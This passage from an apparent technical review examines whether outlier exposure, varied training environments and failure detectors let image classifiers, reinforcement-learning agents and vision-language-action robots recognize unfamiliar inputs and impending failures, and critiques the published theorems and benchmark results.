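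Outlier exposure produces large gains on small benchmarks. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, used the same setting as Li and colleagues, where 95% of familiar images pass, and measured the share of unfamiliar images that wrongly pass too. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure cut the average share over six sets of unfamiliar images from 59.0% to 9.7%. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 80.3% to 19.5%. However, *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) found that although outlier exposure lowered a network's confidence on unfamiliar scene photographs, its scores for them still overlapped noticeably with its scores for familiar images.

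Developers also have to choose the outliers carefully. In *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer 300,000 random images from which they removed the CIFAR classes and the classes of two scene collections that researchers often use as tests. Leaving in the CIFAR classes would have taught the model to treat familiar images as unfamiliar. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that a large collection of web pages can serve as outliers, but a developer working on translation from a less widely spoken language may not have such a collection.

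### Why more kinds of outlier should help

Yao and colleagues make the most explicit argument for variety. They sort outliers into groups by what they show, such as birds and boats, and call one collection more diverse than another if it contains all the same groups and at least one more, such as furniture. This definition can rank two collections only when one contains every group in the other, so it can't be used to tell whether birds and boats are more varied than furniture and fruit, or how much a new group adds. Tamang and colleagues call the diversity of outliers "rather unquantifiable in practice".

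The argument treats detection as a yes-or-no problem, in which a detector $h$ labels each input familiar or unfamiliar. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a detector trained on $M$ examples has an error on real test inputs of at most

$$\hat\epsilon(h) + \epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h'\in\mathcal{H}^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon(h',h^*_{\text{ood}}) + \mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta.$$

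The first term is the detector's error on its training data. The second compares the detector with one that is ideal for that data. Yao and colleagues expect successful training to bring both terms close to zero. $\mathcal{R}_m$ measures how flexible the family of detectors is, and the square root shrinks as the number of examples grows. $\beta$ is small if some detector in the family does well on every kind of input.

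Variety affects the remaining term, the distribution shift error. This is the largest disagreement on the test inputs between a truly ideal detector and any detector that is ideal on the training data. If a classifier is trained to recognize cats and dogs, and its training outliers are all birds, a detector that flags feathers is perfect on the training data. So is one that flags anything without fur, and so is one that flags everything except cats and dogs. Adding boats to the outliers rules out the feather detector, because it wouldn't flag them. Each new kind of outlier can remove detectors from the set that is ideal on the training data but can't add any, so the largest disagreement can't grow. Yao and colleagues derive their second theorem from this, that more diverse outliers do not raise the upper bound on error.

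This is weaker than it sounds, because "no higher" includes "the same". Adding boats, for example, does not fix the fur rule, which would still let a hamster pass. The theorem also compares two upper limits on error, not the errors themselves, so a detector trained on more kinds of outlier could still make more mistakes. It assumes that every training outlier is unfamiliar and that training still succeeds on the larger collection. The first assumption fails slightly in the paper's own experiments, because the 1,000 ImageNet classes used as outliers overlap with some CIFAR classes. Yao and colleagues cropped the images so that the familiar object would probably be out of view. On the second assumption, *BootOOD* (2025) warns that making one classifier accommodate a wide variety of outliers can lower its accuracy on familiar inputs.

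There is another problem with reading the theorem as support for the recognition hypothesis. A detector can fit training outliers of birds and boats by flagging only birds and boats and letting everything else pass. The proof relies on networks flexible enough to approximate almost any rule, including this one. This detector's distribution shift error is the share of test inputs that are outliers of a kind missing from training. If half of the test inputs are unfamiliar and the training outliers cover 30% of those, the error is 35%. Extending the coverage to 40% reduces it to 30%. The theorem therefore guarantees only the improvement that the coverage hypothesis predicts. Real networks may well do better than the worst detector that fits the training data, but experiments would have to show that.

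*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) compares actual worst-case errors, though in a much simpler setting. Familiar inputs form a tight cluster around one point, and unfamiliar inputs form another at a fixed distance from it, in a direction not known in advance. If the training outliers all lie in one direction, the best detector draws a flat boundary halfway towards them. It then accepts every input from a test cluster on the opposite side as familiar, which gives an error of 50% when half the test inputs are unfamiliar. If the training outliers surround the familiar cluster, the best boundary is a sphere around it, and the error is zero.

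The second result requires outliers in every direction, which is harder to achieve in higher dimensions. In the same geometry, an unfamiliar cluster lies beyond the halfway boundary only if its direction is within 60 degrees of a training direction. One training direction covers a third of the possible directions in two dimensions and a quarter in three, but only about one in 20 million in a hundred dimensions. Images and sentences have far more dimensions than that, although real outliers are not spread evenly over all of them, so the problem should be less severe in practice.

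The distance between the training outliers and the familiar data also matters. The boundary lies halfway between them, so distant outliers leave a wide gap in which nearer ones can be mistaken for familiar data. Mirzaei and colleagues took two existing methods that used everyday photographs as outliers and replaced the photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise. Both methods became notably worse at telling CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 pictures.

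### Experiments with more kinds of outlier

Yao and colleagues illustrate their theorem with points in a plane. Three clusters represent the known classes, and each cluster placed away from them represents one class of outlier. A network trained with ten outlier classes detected only some unfamiliar points, because it had fitted those ten too closely. A network trained with 1,000 classes did better. But in two dimensions, a thousand clusters may cover most of the unfamiliar space, so both hypotheses predict this improvement.

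A second experiment varied the number of classes and the number of images separately. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the researchers fixed the outlier set at 10% of its full size, or about 128,000 images, and reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 100. Detection became significantly worse for every method they tried. When they kept all 1,000 classes and cut the number of images to a tenth, performance stayed fairly stable. Zhu, Yu and colleagues found something similar in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023). They divided outliers into five groups by diversity, and the most varied group gave the best detection.

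So variety matters more than quantity, at least over this range, but the experiment does not show why. Removing 900 outlier classes probably also removes most of the ones that resembled the test images, and under the coverage hypothesis that alone would cause a decline. To decide between the hypotheses, someone would have to score each test image by its distance from the nearest remaining outlier class. Controlled experiments that vary only the number of outlier classes still seem scarce, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

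Varied outliers are costly to collect, so Yao and colleagues also manufacture them. Their method, diverseMix, blends pairs of outliers and gives more weight to whichever of the two the current model finds more familiar. On CIFAR-100 the pass rate was 8.5%, against 16.3% for the same training without blending. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.9%, against 5.4%. Ordinary Mixup achieved a little under half of each improvement, so much of the gain seems to come from emphasizing the right outliers. Adding noise to outliers or masking parts of them, which changes how they look but not what they show, did not help. (For changes of colour, the paper contains two conflicting sets of figures.)

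The results behind these averages vary widely. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, diverseMix let through almost none of the images in two collections of scenes but 26.6% of those in a third, Places365. Since all three show scenes, the detector may have been responding partly to something other than content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) suggests that when the training outliers come from a different dataset than the familiar images, a detector tends to learn differences between the two datasets, such as how their makers processed the pictures, and this may not carry over to a new source.

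Results are much poorer when the familiar images and the training outliers come from the same collection. Yao and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and the other 800 as outliers. Plain outlier exposure lowered the average pass rate only from 60.9% to 56.6%. The rate fell from 70.4% to 59.1% on test sets near ImageNet but rose slightly on far ones, from 54.5% to 55.0%. DiverseMix did somewhat better on the far sets, at 48.6%. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar test with 100 familiar classes and 800 outlier classes, in which plain outlier exposure had a pass rate of 69.2%. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%.

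### Which outliers go unnoticed

Developers can also add an "anything else" class for outliers and use the probability the model assigns to it to detect them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, describes this as roughly the best a detector can do when its developer knows in advance which outliers it will encounter. Li and colleagues tested the method on outliers that were not used in training. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

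The coverage hypothesis predicts this result, but the experiment used only two kinds of outlier, which is hardly varied, so it cannot show that training on a thousand kinds would fail in the same way. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that an "anything else" class works only if its examples have something in common and represent what the system will later encounter. They consider this unrealistic for uses such as autonomous driving, where unexpected situations differ from one another.

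They also tested outlier exposure itself, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a broad set of natural images as outliers. It improved detection on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. Digits look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, so a model that had learned to detect unfamiliar images in general should have detected them easily. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how much digits also differ from the natural images in the outlier set. The network seems to have become less confident on images that resembled its training outliers, rather than on unfamiliar images in general.

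### Doubts about familiar things

In the same experiment, outlier exposure made the network worse at classifying pictures it should still have recognized. Li and colleagues tested it on pictures of its own ten classes from other collections and on corrupted versions of its test pictures. Its accuracy on these was more than ten percentage points lower than that of a network with standard training.

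Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma". Sensitivity to new classes can conflict with robustness to new appearances of old ones, since training that makes a network doubt one kind of unfamiliar input may make it doubt the other. They derive a lower limit on the model's error under covariate shift:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{cov}} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} - \log K\big)^{1/2} - 2d.$$

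Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier term of the loss, without its weight, averaged over new classes at test time, and $C$ is a constant. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the model is completely unsure. As the model becomes less sure about new classes, the square root subtracts less, and the lower bound on the model's error on familiar classes rises. $d$ measures how differently the network can behave on familiar and new inputs. If $d$ is large, the bound is too low to matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice, because unfamiliar inputs are so varied that some will always look like familiar ones.

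Like the diversity theorem, this one concerns a bound on the error, not the error itself. "Error" here also means cross-entropy, which penalizes low confidence even when the answer is right. A classifier that gives "dog" 15% and each of nine other classes a little over 9% identifies a dog correctly but still scores badly. However, the experiments also show a loss of accuracy. The researchers compared networks trained with and without outliers on familiar images with added noise. Their remedy is DUL, the third method in the table.

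| Familiar data | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.3% | 56.3% | 12.5% |
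| 200 ImageNet classes | No outliers | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. On ImageNet there was almost no conflict, but outlier exposure also achieved little there. The weight $\lambda$ matters too. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.0005 cut the pass rate from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger cut the pass rate only a little further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate to 18.5%. The smaller weight therefore achieved most of the reduction in the pass rate with less than half of the increase in the error rate.

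In DUL, short for decoupled uncertainty learning, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average gives the class probabilities, and its spread shows how firmly the data supports them. A single set of probabilities mixes the two together. For example, someone might put the chance of heads at 50% after tossing a coin a thousand times, or before seeing it land at all. The average is the same, but the spread is much wider in the second case. DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier on outliers so that the spread grows while the average stays close to what it was. A wide spread then signals an unfamiliar input, and the class probabilities remain usable on noisy pictures.

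DUL only partly solves overconfidence. It isn't meant to lower the class probabilities for an unfamiliar object, so a network that called a dog a truck with 95% confidence may continue to do so, and only a system that checks the spread will get a warning. This separate signal does seem necessary. When Zhang and colleagues modified plain outlier exposure to leave the class probabilities unchanged, accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.4%, but the pass rate rose to 29.6%. DUL also still learns from a chosen set of outliers, and nothing in it is designed to help with outliers unlike those.

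### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Outlier exposure sets the same target for every outlier, harmful or not. If it worked perfectly on the kitchen robot, the robot would respond the same way to the sealed jar and to a fruit it had never seen. The training could teach it that both are unfamiliar, but not that the jar is the greater risk.

The uniform target also means something different when there are only two labels. A classifier of ten kinds of animal can avoid choosing by giving each one 10%, but when the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the uniform answer is a risk estimate of 50%. If 2% of unfamiliar scenes are dangerous, that estimate is 48 percentage points too high on average, and a robot that stops when the estimated risk reaches 10% would stop for every new fruit. A 2% target would be right on average, but the robot would then heat the jar. One number cannot express both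 how risky a scene seems and how unfamiliar it is. A separate signal for unfamiliarity, as in DUL, would let the robot keep its risk estimate and still ask a person about the jar.

The trade-off between detecting and generalizing could also cause missed dangers. A hot pan seen through steam is a known hazard in unusual conditions, similar to a noisy photograph of a familiar object. A kitchen robot that has learned to doubt unusual-looking scenes may get worse at recognizing the pan, even though its safety training covered hot pans thoroughly.

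New hazards that look like ordinary objects, such as the sealed jar, are even harder to spot, for the same reason that hamsters and mice were in Li and colleagues' experiment. Adding sealed jars to the outliers would probably solve that case, but a developer who thinks of doing so has already identified the hazard and could label it dangerous.

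## Can agents and robots trained in many environments tell when they are about to fail?

Unlike a classifier labeling a single image, a robot or game-playing agent acts many times in a row, so one misstep can make a disaster unavoidable several moves later. This delay also allows time for a warning, if something measurable changes before the failure. Developers hope that an agent trained in many environments will either avoid the danger in a new one or give some sign that it is in trouble.

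*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early controlled test of this question. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The researchers varied the number of environments an agent trained in, then put it in new ones.

### Lava on new maps

The simplest worlds were 5×5 grids with one goal square and one lava square. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava, and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching lava as a catastrophe. All the maps had the same rules, and the test maps came from the same source as the training maps. Lava was therefore a known danger in a new place, which makes this an easier test than one with a novel danger.

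Even so, the standard agent walked into lava on some new maps after training on 1,000 others. This agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and takes the one with the highest estimate. According to Kenton and colleagues, earlier work on similar gridworlds showed that perfect generalization was possible with 10,000 training environments, so variety can solve the problem when the worlds are this small. They were more interested in cases where a developer has far fewer environments.

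Two fixes helped, even with very few training maps. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates. The other was a blocker, a classifier trained on the agent's own past moves to predict which ones end in lava. If the blocker rated a move too dangerous, the agent tried its next-best move, and if no move passed, the episode ended. In one example, an agent using only one of the nine networks would have stepped into the lava, but averaging all nine prevented this, and so did the blocker. With more than 100 training maps, however, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the plain agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

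Similar methods did not significantly reduce deaths in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on 10 levels, five on 25, five on 50 and five on 200. On new levels, the agents fell into lava about as often when each group of five voted or averaged their preferences. The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid, where the agent makes the fatal move one step before it reaches the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, cannot change course enough to escape, and lands in the lava several steps later.

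They then asked whether the agents could at least call for help. Each of the five had a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. The alarm used a weighted sum of the average estimate $\mu$ and the spread between the estimates $\sigma$:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma.$$

On 1,000 new levels, the spread improved predictions of a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels or when the window grew to ten steps. The most accurate warnings therefore came when the agent was probably already in the air.

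Two things could explain why disagreement contributed less after broader training. Models tend to disagree less as they train on more data, as the image experiments showed, so their disagreement may have become less informative. Or their average estimate may have become better at predicting falls, which would be good news but would leave less for disagreement to add. Either way, training on more levels did not make disagreement a better warning sign, contrary to what the recognition hypothesis predicts.

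### Caution from varied simulators

A developer can also use varied training to teach a model how much environments differ, and then have the agent act cautiously in a new one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this called CARL. The agent first practises in simulators, where crashes do no harm. A property the agent can't observe directly, such as the width of its car, changes from episode to episode. One group of neural networks learns to predict what each action will lead to, and a second learns to predict which situations are catastrophic.

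In the new environment, the agent imagines many sequences of actions and scores each sequence $A$ by

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the caution. To get $g$, the agent takes the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up the shares. Suppose there are five networks and $\lambda$ is 50. A tight turn has a predicted reward of 100, but three of the five networks predict that the car will touch the edge of the road at one point. Its score is 100 − 50 × 0.6 = 70. A wide turn with a predicted reward of 90 and no predicted collisions wins.

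The agent trained with cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide. In tests with a width of 0.2, CARL was the only method that completed the turn, and most of the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. In a second task, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart after training with lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. With poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL mostly just kept the pole up longer. CARL also did best when a simulated running robot had to cope with a disabled joint that had worked throughout training.

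One comparison method had the same varied practice as CARL and also kept learning in the new environment, but instead of following the caution rule, it always chose the plan with the highest expected reward. It did well within the training range but collided more often as the cars got wider, so varied training alone was not enough to make it safe. Zhang and colleagues did not test the caution rule with narrow training, so their results can't show how much the variety contributed to CARL's success.

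The form of caution also mattered. A second version of CARL ignored catastrophe labels and judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. On the running robot, its reward was about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the method without caution and about 1,400 for the main version. In a task where a robotic hand rotated two balls, the second version dropped them more often than the method without caution.

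It is also unclear whether CARL recognized that the wide cars were unfamiliar. The penalty applies only if some of the networks predict a catastrophe, and networks trained on narrow cars may not predict one for a wide car in a spot where a narrow car would fit. The networks had learned that risk rises towards the edge of the road. When the researchers compared planning with and without the penalty, using the same networks, the car with the penalty drove more slowly and took a wider turn. This gives a wider car the extra margin it needs, whether or not the networks recognize it as unfamiliar. It would help much less with a danger in the middle of the road.

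### Reading a robot's internal features

Many current robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations of many tasks, which gives them the varied experience that the gridworld agents lacked, but they still fail often. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) collects published evaluations in which success rates were as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks and dropped to 30–60% on new ones.

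SAFE is a separate failure detector that reads the VLA model's features. At each step, the VLA model condenses the images and the instruction into a long list of numbers, from which its last layer computes the movement. The detector takes this list, $e_t$, just before the last layer and passes it through a small network $g$. In one version, it converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function and adds it to a running total:

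$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The total climbs faster when the features look like those of failing runs. For training, the researchers label each run only as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. The detector learns to give failed runs high scores at every step and successful runs low ones. "Failure" here means not completing the task, so a robot that does as instructed but causes harm counts as a success.

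Such a detector may work on new tasks because robots can fail in similar ways at different tasks. When Gu and colleagues plotted one VLA model's features on a simulated benchmark, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In the main type of failure, the arm moved unstably and ended up in odd positions, outside the camera's view. This looks much the same whether the task involves a pot or a book, so the detector can catch it on a new task without recognizing anything new about the task. On a physical robot with more varied tasks, the features of failed and successful runs did not separate clearly in the plot.

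### Setting the alarm

A detector's score can trigger an alarm only after someone chooses the level at which the robot stops. Conformal prediction can set that level with a guarantee about false alarms. The simplest form needs only a set of successful runs that the detector did not train on.

Suppose a developer has 99 such calibration runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The developer records the highest score in each run, sorts these scores, and sets the threshold at the 90th smallest. If the robot's next successful run comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The alarm goes off only if that score is in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. In general, with $n$ calibration runs and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$,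 rounded up.

This argument holds however good the detector is and however its scores are distributed, as long as the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. SAFE uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during a run, but it also assumes exchangeability.

An unfamiliar task can push the false-alarm rate above the intended 10%. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and successful runs of a new task score 0.1 higher than successful runs of the old ones, perhaps because the robot hesitates around an object it doesn't know. Every successful run that would have scored above 0.5 now sets off the alarm. If 30 of the 99 calibration scores were above 0.5, the false-alarm rate would be about 30%. More calibration runs of the old tasks would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of a threshold that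 is wrong for the new task.

The guarantee also covers only successful runs. It doesn't require the alarm to catch any minimum share of failures, so a detector that produced random scores could satisfy it.

Small calibration sets can also make the alarm threshold too high. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used only 20 successful runs for calibration and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. The standard formula for the threshold's rank among the scores gives 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20. The threshold is therefore the highest of the 20 scores, and one odd run can set it far too high. On a task with blocks, one detector ranked failures well above successes but caught only 7% of the failures at its calibrated threshold.

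### Tasks the detector never saw

Gu and colleagues tested detectors on tasks left out of the detectors' training. In simulation, they held out three of ten household tasks in one benchmark and one of four tasks for each of two robots in another. On a physical arm, they ran 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out three tasks. They repeated the experiments with different tasks held out. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

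| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Physical robot, seen tasks | Physical robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to nearest stored runs | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

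In simulation, SAFE lost only a few points on unseen tasks. On the physical robot, the best version fell from 0.87 to 0.64, and some alternatives were at or below chance. (Random network distillation measures novelty by how badly one network imitates another on a given input.)

The simulated results look better partly because the "unseen" tasks were tasks the detector had not seen. In the household benchmark, these tasks were probably familiar to the VLA models, because their developers had already fine-tuned them on that benchmark. Variety in the VLA models' training may therefore explain much of the detector's success, by producing features with a similar meaning across tasks. On the physical robot, the researchers added no demonstrations of the test tasks, and the detector's performance fell much further. This is consistent with a detector extending to new tasks only as far as the VLA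 model's own training does, but the physical tasks were also more diverse, and Gu and colleagues think the failures had less in common. They did not vary how many tasks the detector trained on, so we can't tell from their results whether training it on more tasks would have closed the gap.

False alarms also rose when Gu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones. The false-alarm rate exceeded the intended level on three of the five combinations of VLA model and benchmark, and stayed close to it on the other two.

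So successful runs on new tasks can look like failures. Novelty detectors should be especially likely to make this mistake, because many learn what successful runs look like and treat any departure as a fault. Gu and colleagues consider that assumption too restrictive for robots meant to attempt new tasks. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that varied scenes and new instructions "can easily be misclassified as OOD anomalies".

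Neither paper measured this for a pure novelty detector. The distance-based detectors in the table compared each run with past failures as well as past successes, which should have made them less likely to treat every new scene as a failure. Their performance still dropped more than SAFE's on unseen simulated tasks.

### More variety for the detector

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of how the detector's own training data affects its performance. They froze the VLA models, so any improvement had to come from the detector. They added perturbed runs, with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction, to the detector's training data, its calibration data or both. The simulated test used a benchmark with many kinds of change to the scene and instruction. The physical test included clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

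The table gives F1 scores, which are high only when both recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real failures) are high. Each score is averaged over nine alarm settings, with tolerated false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are VLA models.

| Perturbed runs used in | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Physical robot, π0 | Physical robot, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
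| Neither (SAFE) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| No detector: always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Perturbed runs helped in every column, but the last row puts the gains in perspective. Where most runs fail, always predicting failure gets a high F1 score while being useless as an alarm. With π0 on the physical robot, even the best detector scored below it. (The paper also reports ROC-AUC, but computes it in a way that gives this constant prediction a score of 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so those figures aren't comparable with Gu and colleagues'.)

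Most of the nine settings would also allow far too many false alarms for a working robot. At a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, the F1 score with π0 on the physical robot was 0.17 without perturbed runs, 0.45 with them in training, 0.18 with them in calibration and 0.30 with both. In this case, the improvement came mostly from variety in the detector's training. Training on perturbed runs can change which features the detector responds to, whereas calibrating on them changes only the threshold for the alarm.

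These gains do not show which of the two hypotheses is right. The test changes overlapped with the perturbations, since both included clutter and reworded instructions, and the averages do not show how much of the improvement came from test changes that did not overlap. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that detection may still get worse when a robot meets changes outside the perturbed set.

A further experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that adding variety is enough. The researchers collected runs with three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice and instructions with a negation ("do not place it anywhere except on the plate"). Detectors trained and calibrated on all of these generally did worse than detectors that used only extra objects and ordinary rewordings. The main exception was ROC-AUC for π0, which improved. The test benchmark includes changes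 of lighting and background, so even the coverage hypothesis would have predicted some benefit.

The result is weaker evidence against variety than it first appears. The broader pools, as the paper lists them, leave out the extra objects and ordinary rewordings, so the comparison may be between two kinds of variety rather than between less variety and more. The researchers also kept the total amount of training fixed, so each kind of change got less training as the pool grew. Variety did help within a family of changes. Training on all three kinds of lighting matched or beat training on any one of them, and the same was true of the table surfaces.

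Varied simulated runs can partly replace data from the physical robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a failure detector entirely on simulated runs and calibrated it on perturbed physical runs. It reached an F1 score of 0.52 on the physical robot, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated only on physical runs. The physical dataset was small, with 44 unperturbed training runs for π0, so the detector trained in simulation may have scored higher only because it had more data.

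### Failures that give no sign

Collecting failed runs is expensive and sometimes dangerous, and a collection can include only failures that someone has already seen. VLA-FAIL instead monitors two warning signs that require no examples of failure. These are the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA model's current features and those from its fine-tuning data, and inconsistency between successive plans. A VLA model might plan ten movements, carry out five and then plan again, so the last five movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. These overlapping movements nearly match when a run is going well but often diverge when it is failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold.

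Seligmann and colleagues tested this on six physical tasks and on the simulated benchmark that Rajaprakash and colleagues used. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On the benchmark, the combined detector averaged 0.94 with one VLA model and 0.72 with another. Of the two signals it combines, plan inconsistency picked up failures in which the robot moved jerkily, while feature distance worked better when the robot kept repeating a failed action.

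The detector compares each scene only with the VLA model's fine-tuning data, so broader fine-tuning data would widen the range of scenes it classifies as normal. That should reduce false alarms on harmless changes, but it could also cause the detector to miss failures that fall within the wider range.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. These failures are the robot equivalent of the "unknown unknowns" that Lakkaraju and colleagues described.

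### Does the stated confidence fall?

A robot that must decide whether to continue or ask a person needs an estimate of its probability of success, while an alarm only has to rank situations by risk. VLAConf estimates this probability for the current run. It starts from successful demonstrations alone and uses a method based on coin flips to measure how familiar each moment is.

The researchers attach a random string of +1s and −1s to every moment in the demonstrations and train a small network to predict the strings from the VLA model's features. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurs $n$ times with $n$ different strings, the best prediction is their average, whose entries each have an expected squared size of $1/n$. A small output therefore means that the situation is common in successful runs. The network also uses the current step, because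 an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps an object but a bad sign after it has lifted one.

The derivation applies to situations that occur in the demonstrations. For a situation unlike any of those, the score depends on how the network happens to generalize, a weakness it shares with other familiarity scores. In a second stage, the researchers use a small set of successful and failed runs to fit a two-parameter curve that turns the score into a probability.

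In simulation on familiar tasks, Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with a predictor that gave every run the average success rate. The constant predictor had the better expected calibration error, 0.017 against 0.062, but its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.5, which is chance level, while VLAConf's was 0.876. Like the invented robot that gave 20% every time, the constant predictor could not distinguish runs that would fail from runs that would succeed.

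VLAConf's calibration also looked good on benchmarks with changed objects, layouts, cameras and lighting, after researchers refitted the probability curve using labelled runs from each changed benchmark. With a VLA model called π0.5, its average calibration error was 0.020 on one benchmark and 0.043 on another. These results show that a developer can recalibrate the confidence after seeing how the robot does under the new conditions, but not that confidence would have fallen without this refitting.

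Some of the averages also hide extreme overconfidence. On a set of changes labeled "semantic" in the benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs. VLAConf's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.034. Predicting certain success on every run would have given the same score. Negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rose from 0.15 before the runs started to 0.94 during them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few overconfident failures caused such results. Under the recognition hypothesis, confidence should have been lower on those runs.

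Confidence can still be useful for deciding when to get help. On one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of runs on its own. Using VLAConf to choose the 10% of runs in which a stronger model would briefly take over raised the success rate to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when runs were picked at random. However, this choice relied on complete recordings of the runs, which a working robot would not have. When the stronger model took over in 30% of runs, the success rate was 92.0%, lower than the 94.7% at 10%.

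The physical tests were harder. Across 151 runs, the robot put a cup on a table, placed a toy duck in a cooker or folded a towel. VLAConf's Brier scores on the three tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always predicting each task's overall success rate would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. This comparison slightly favours the constant prediction, because nobody knew the success rates beforehand. Still, VLAConf's confidence estimates were no more accurate on these tasks than the overall success rates, and on towel folding, where half the runs failed, they were less accurate than always predicting 50%.

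## Do robots trained on broad data notice hazards nobody showed them?

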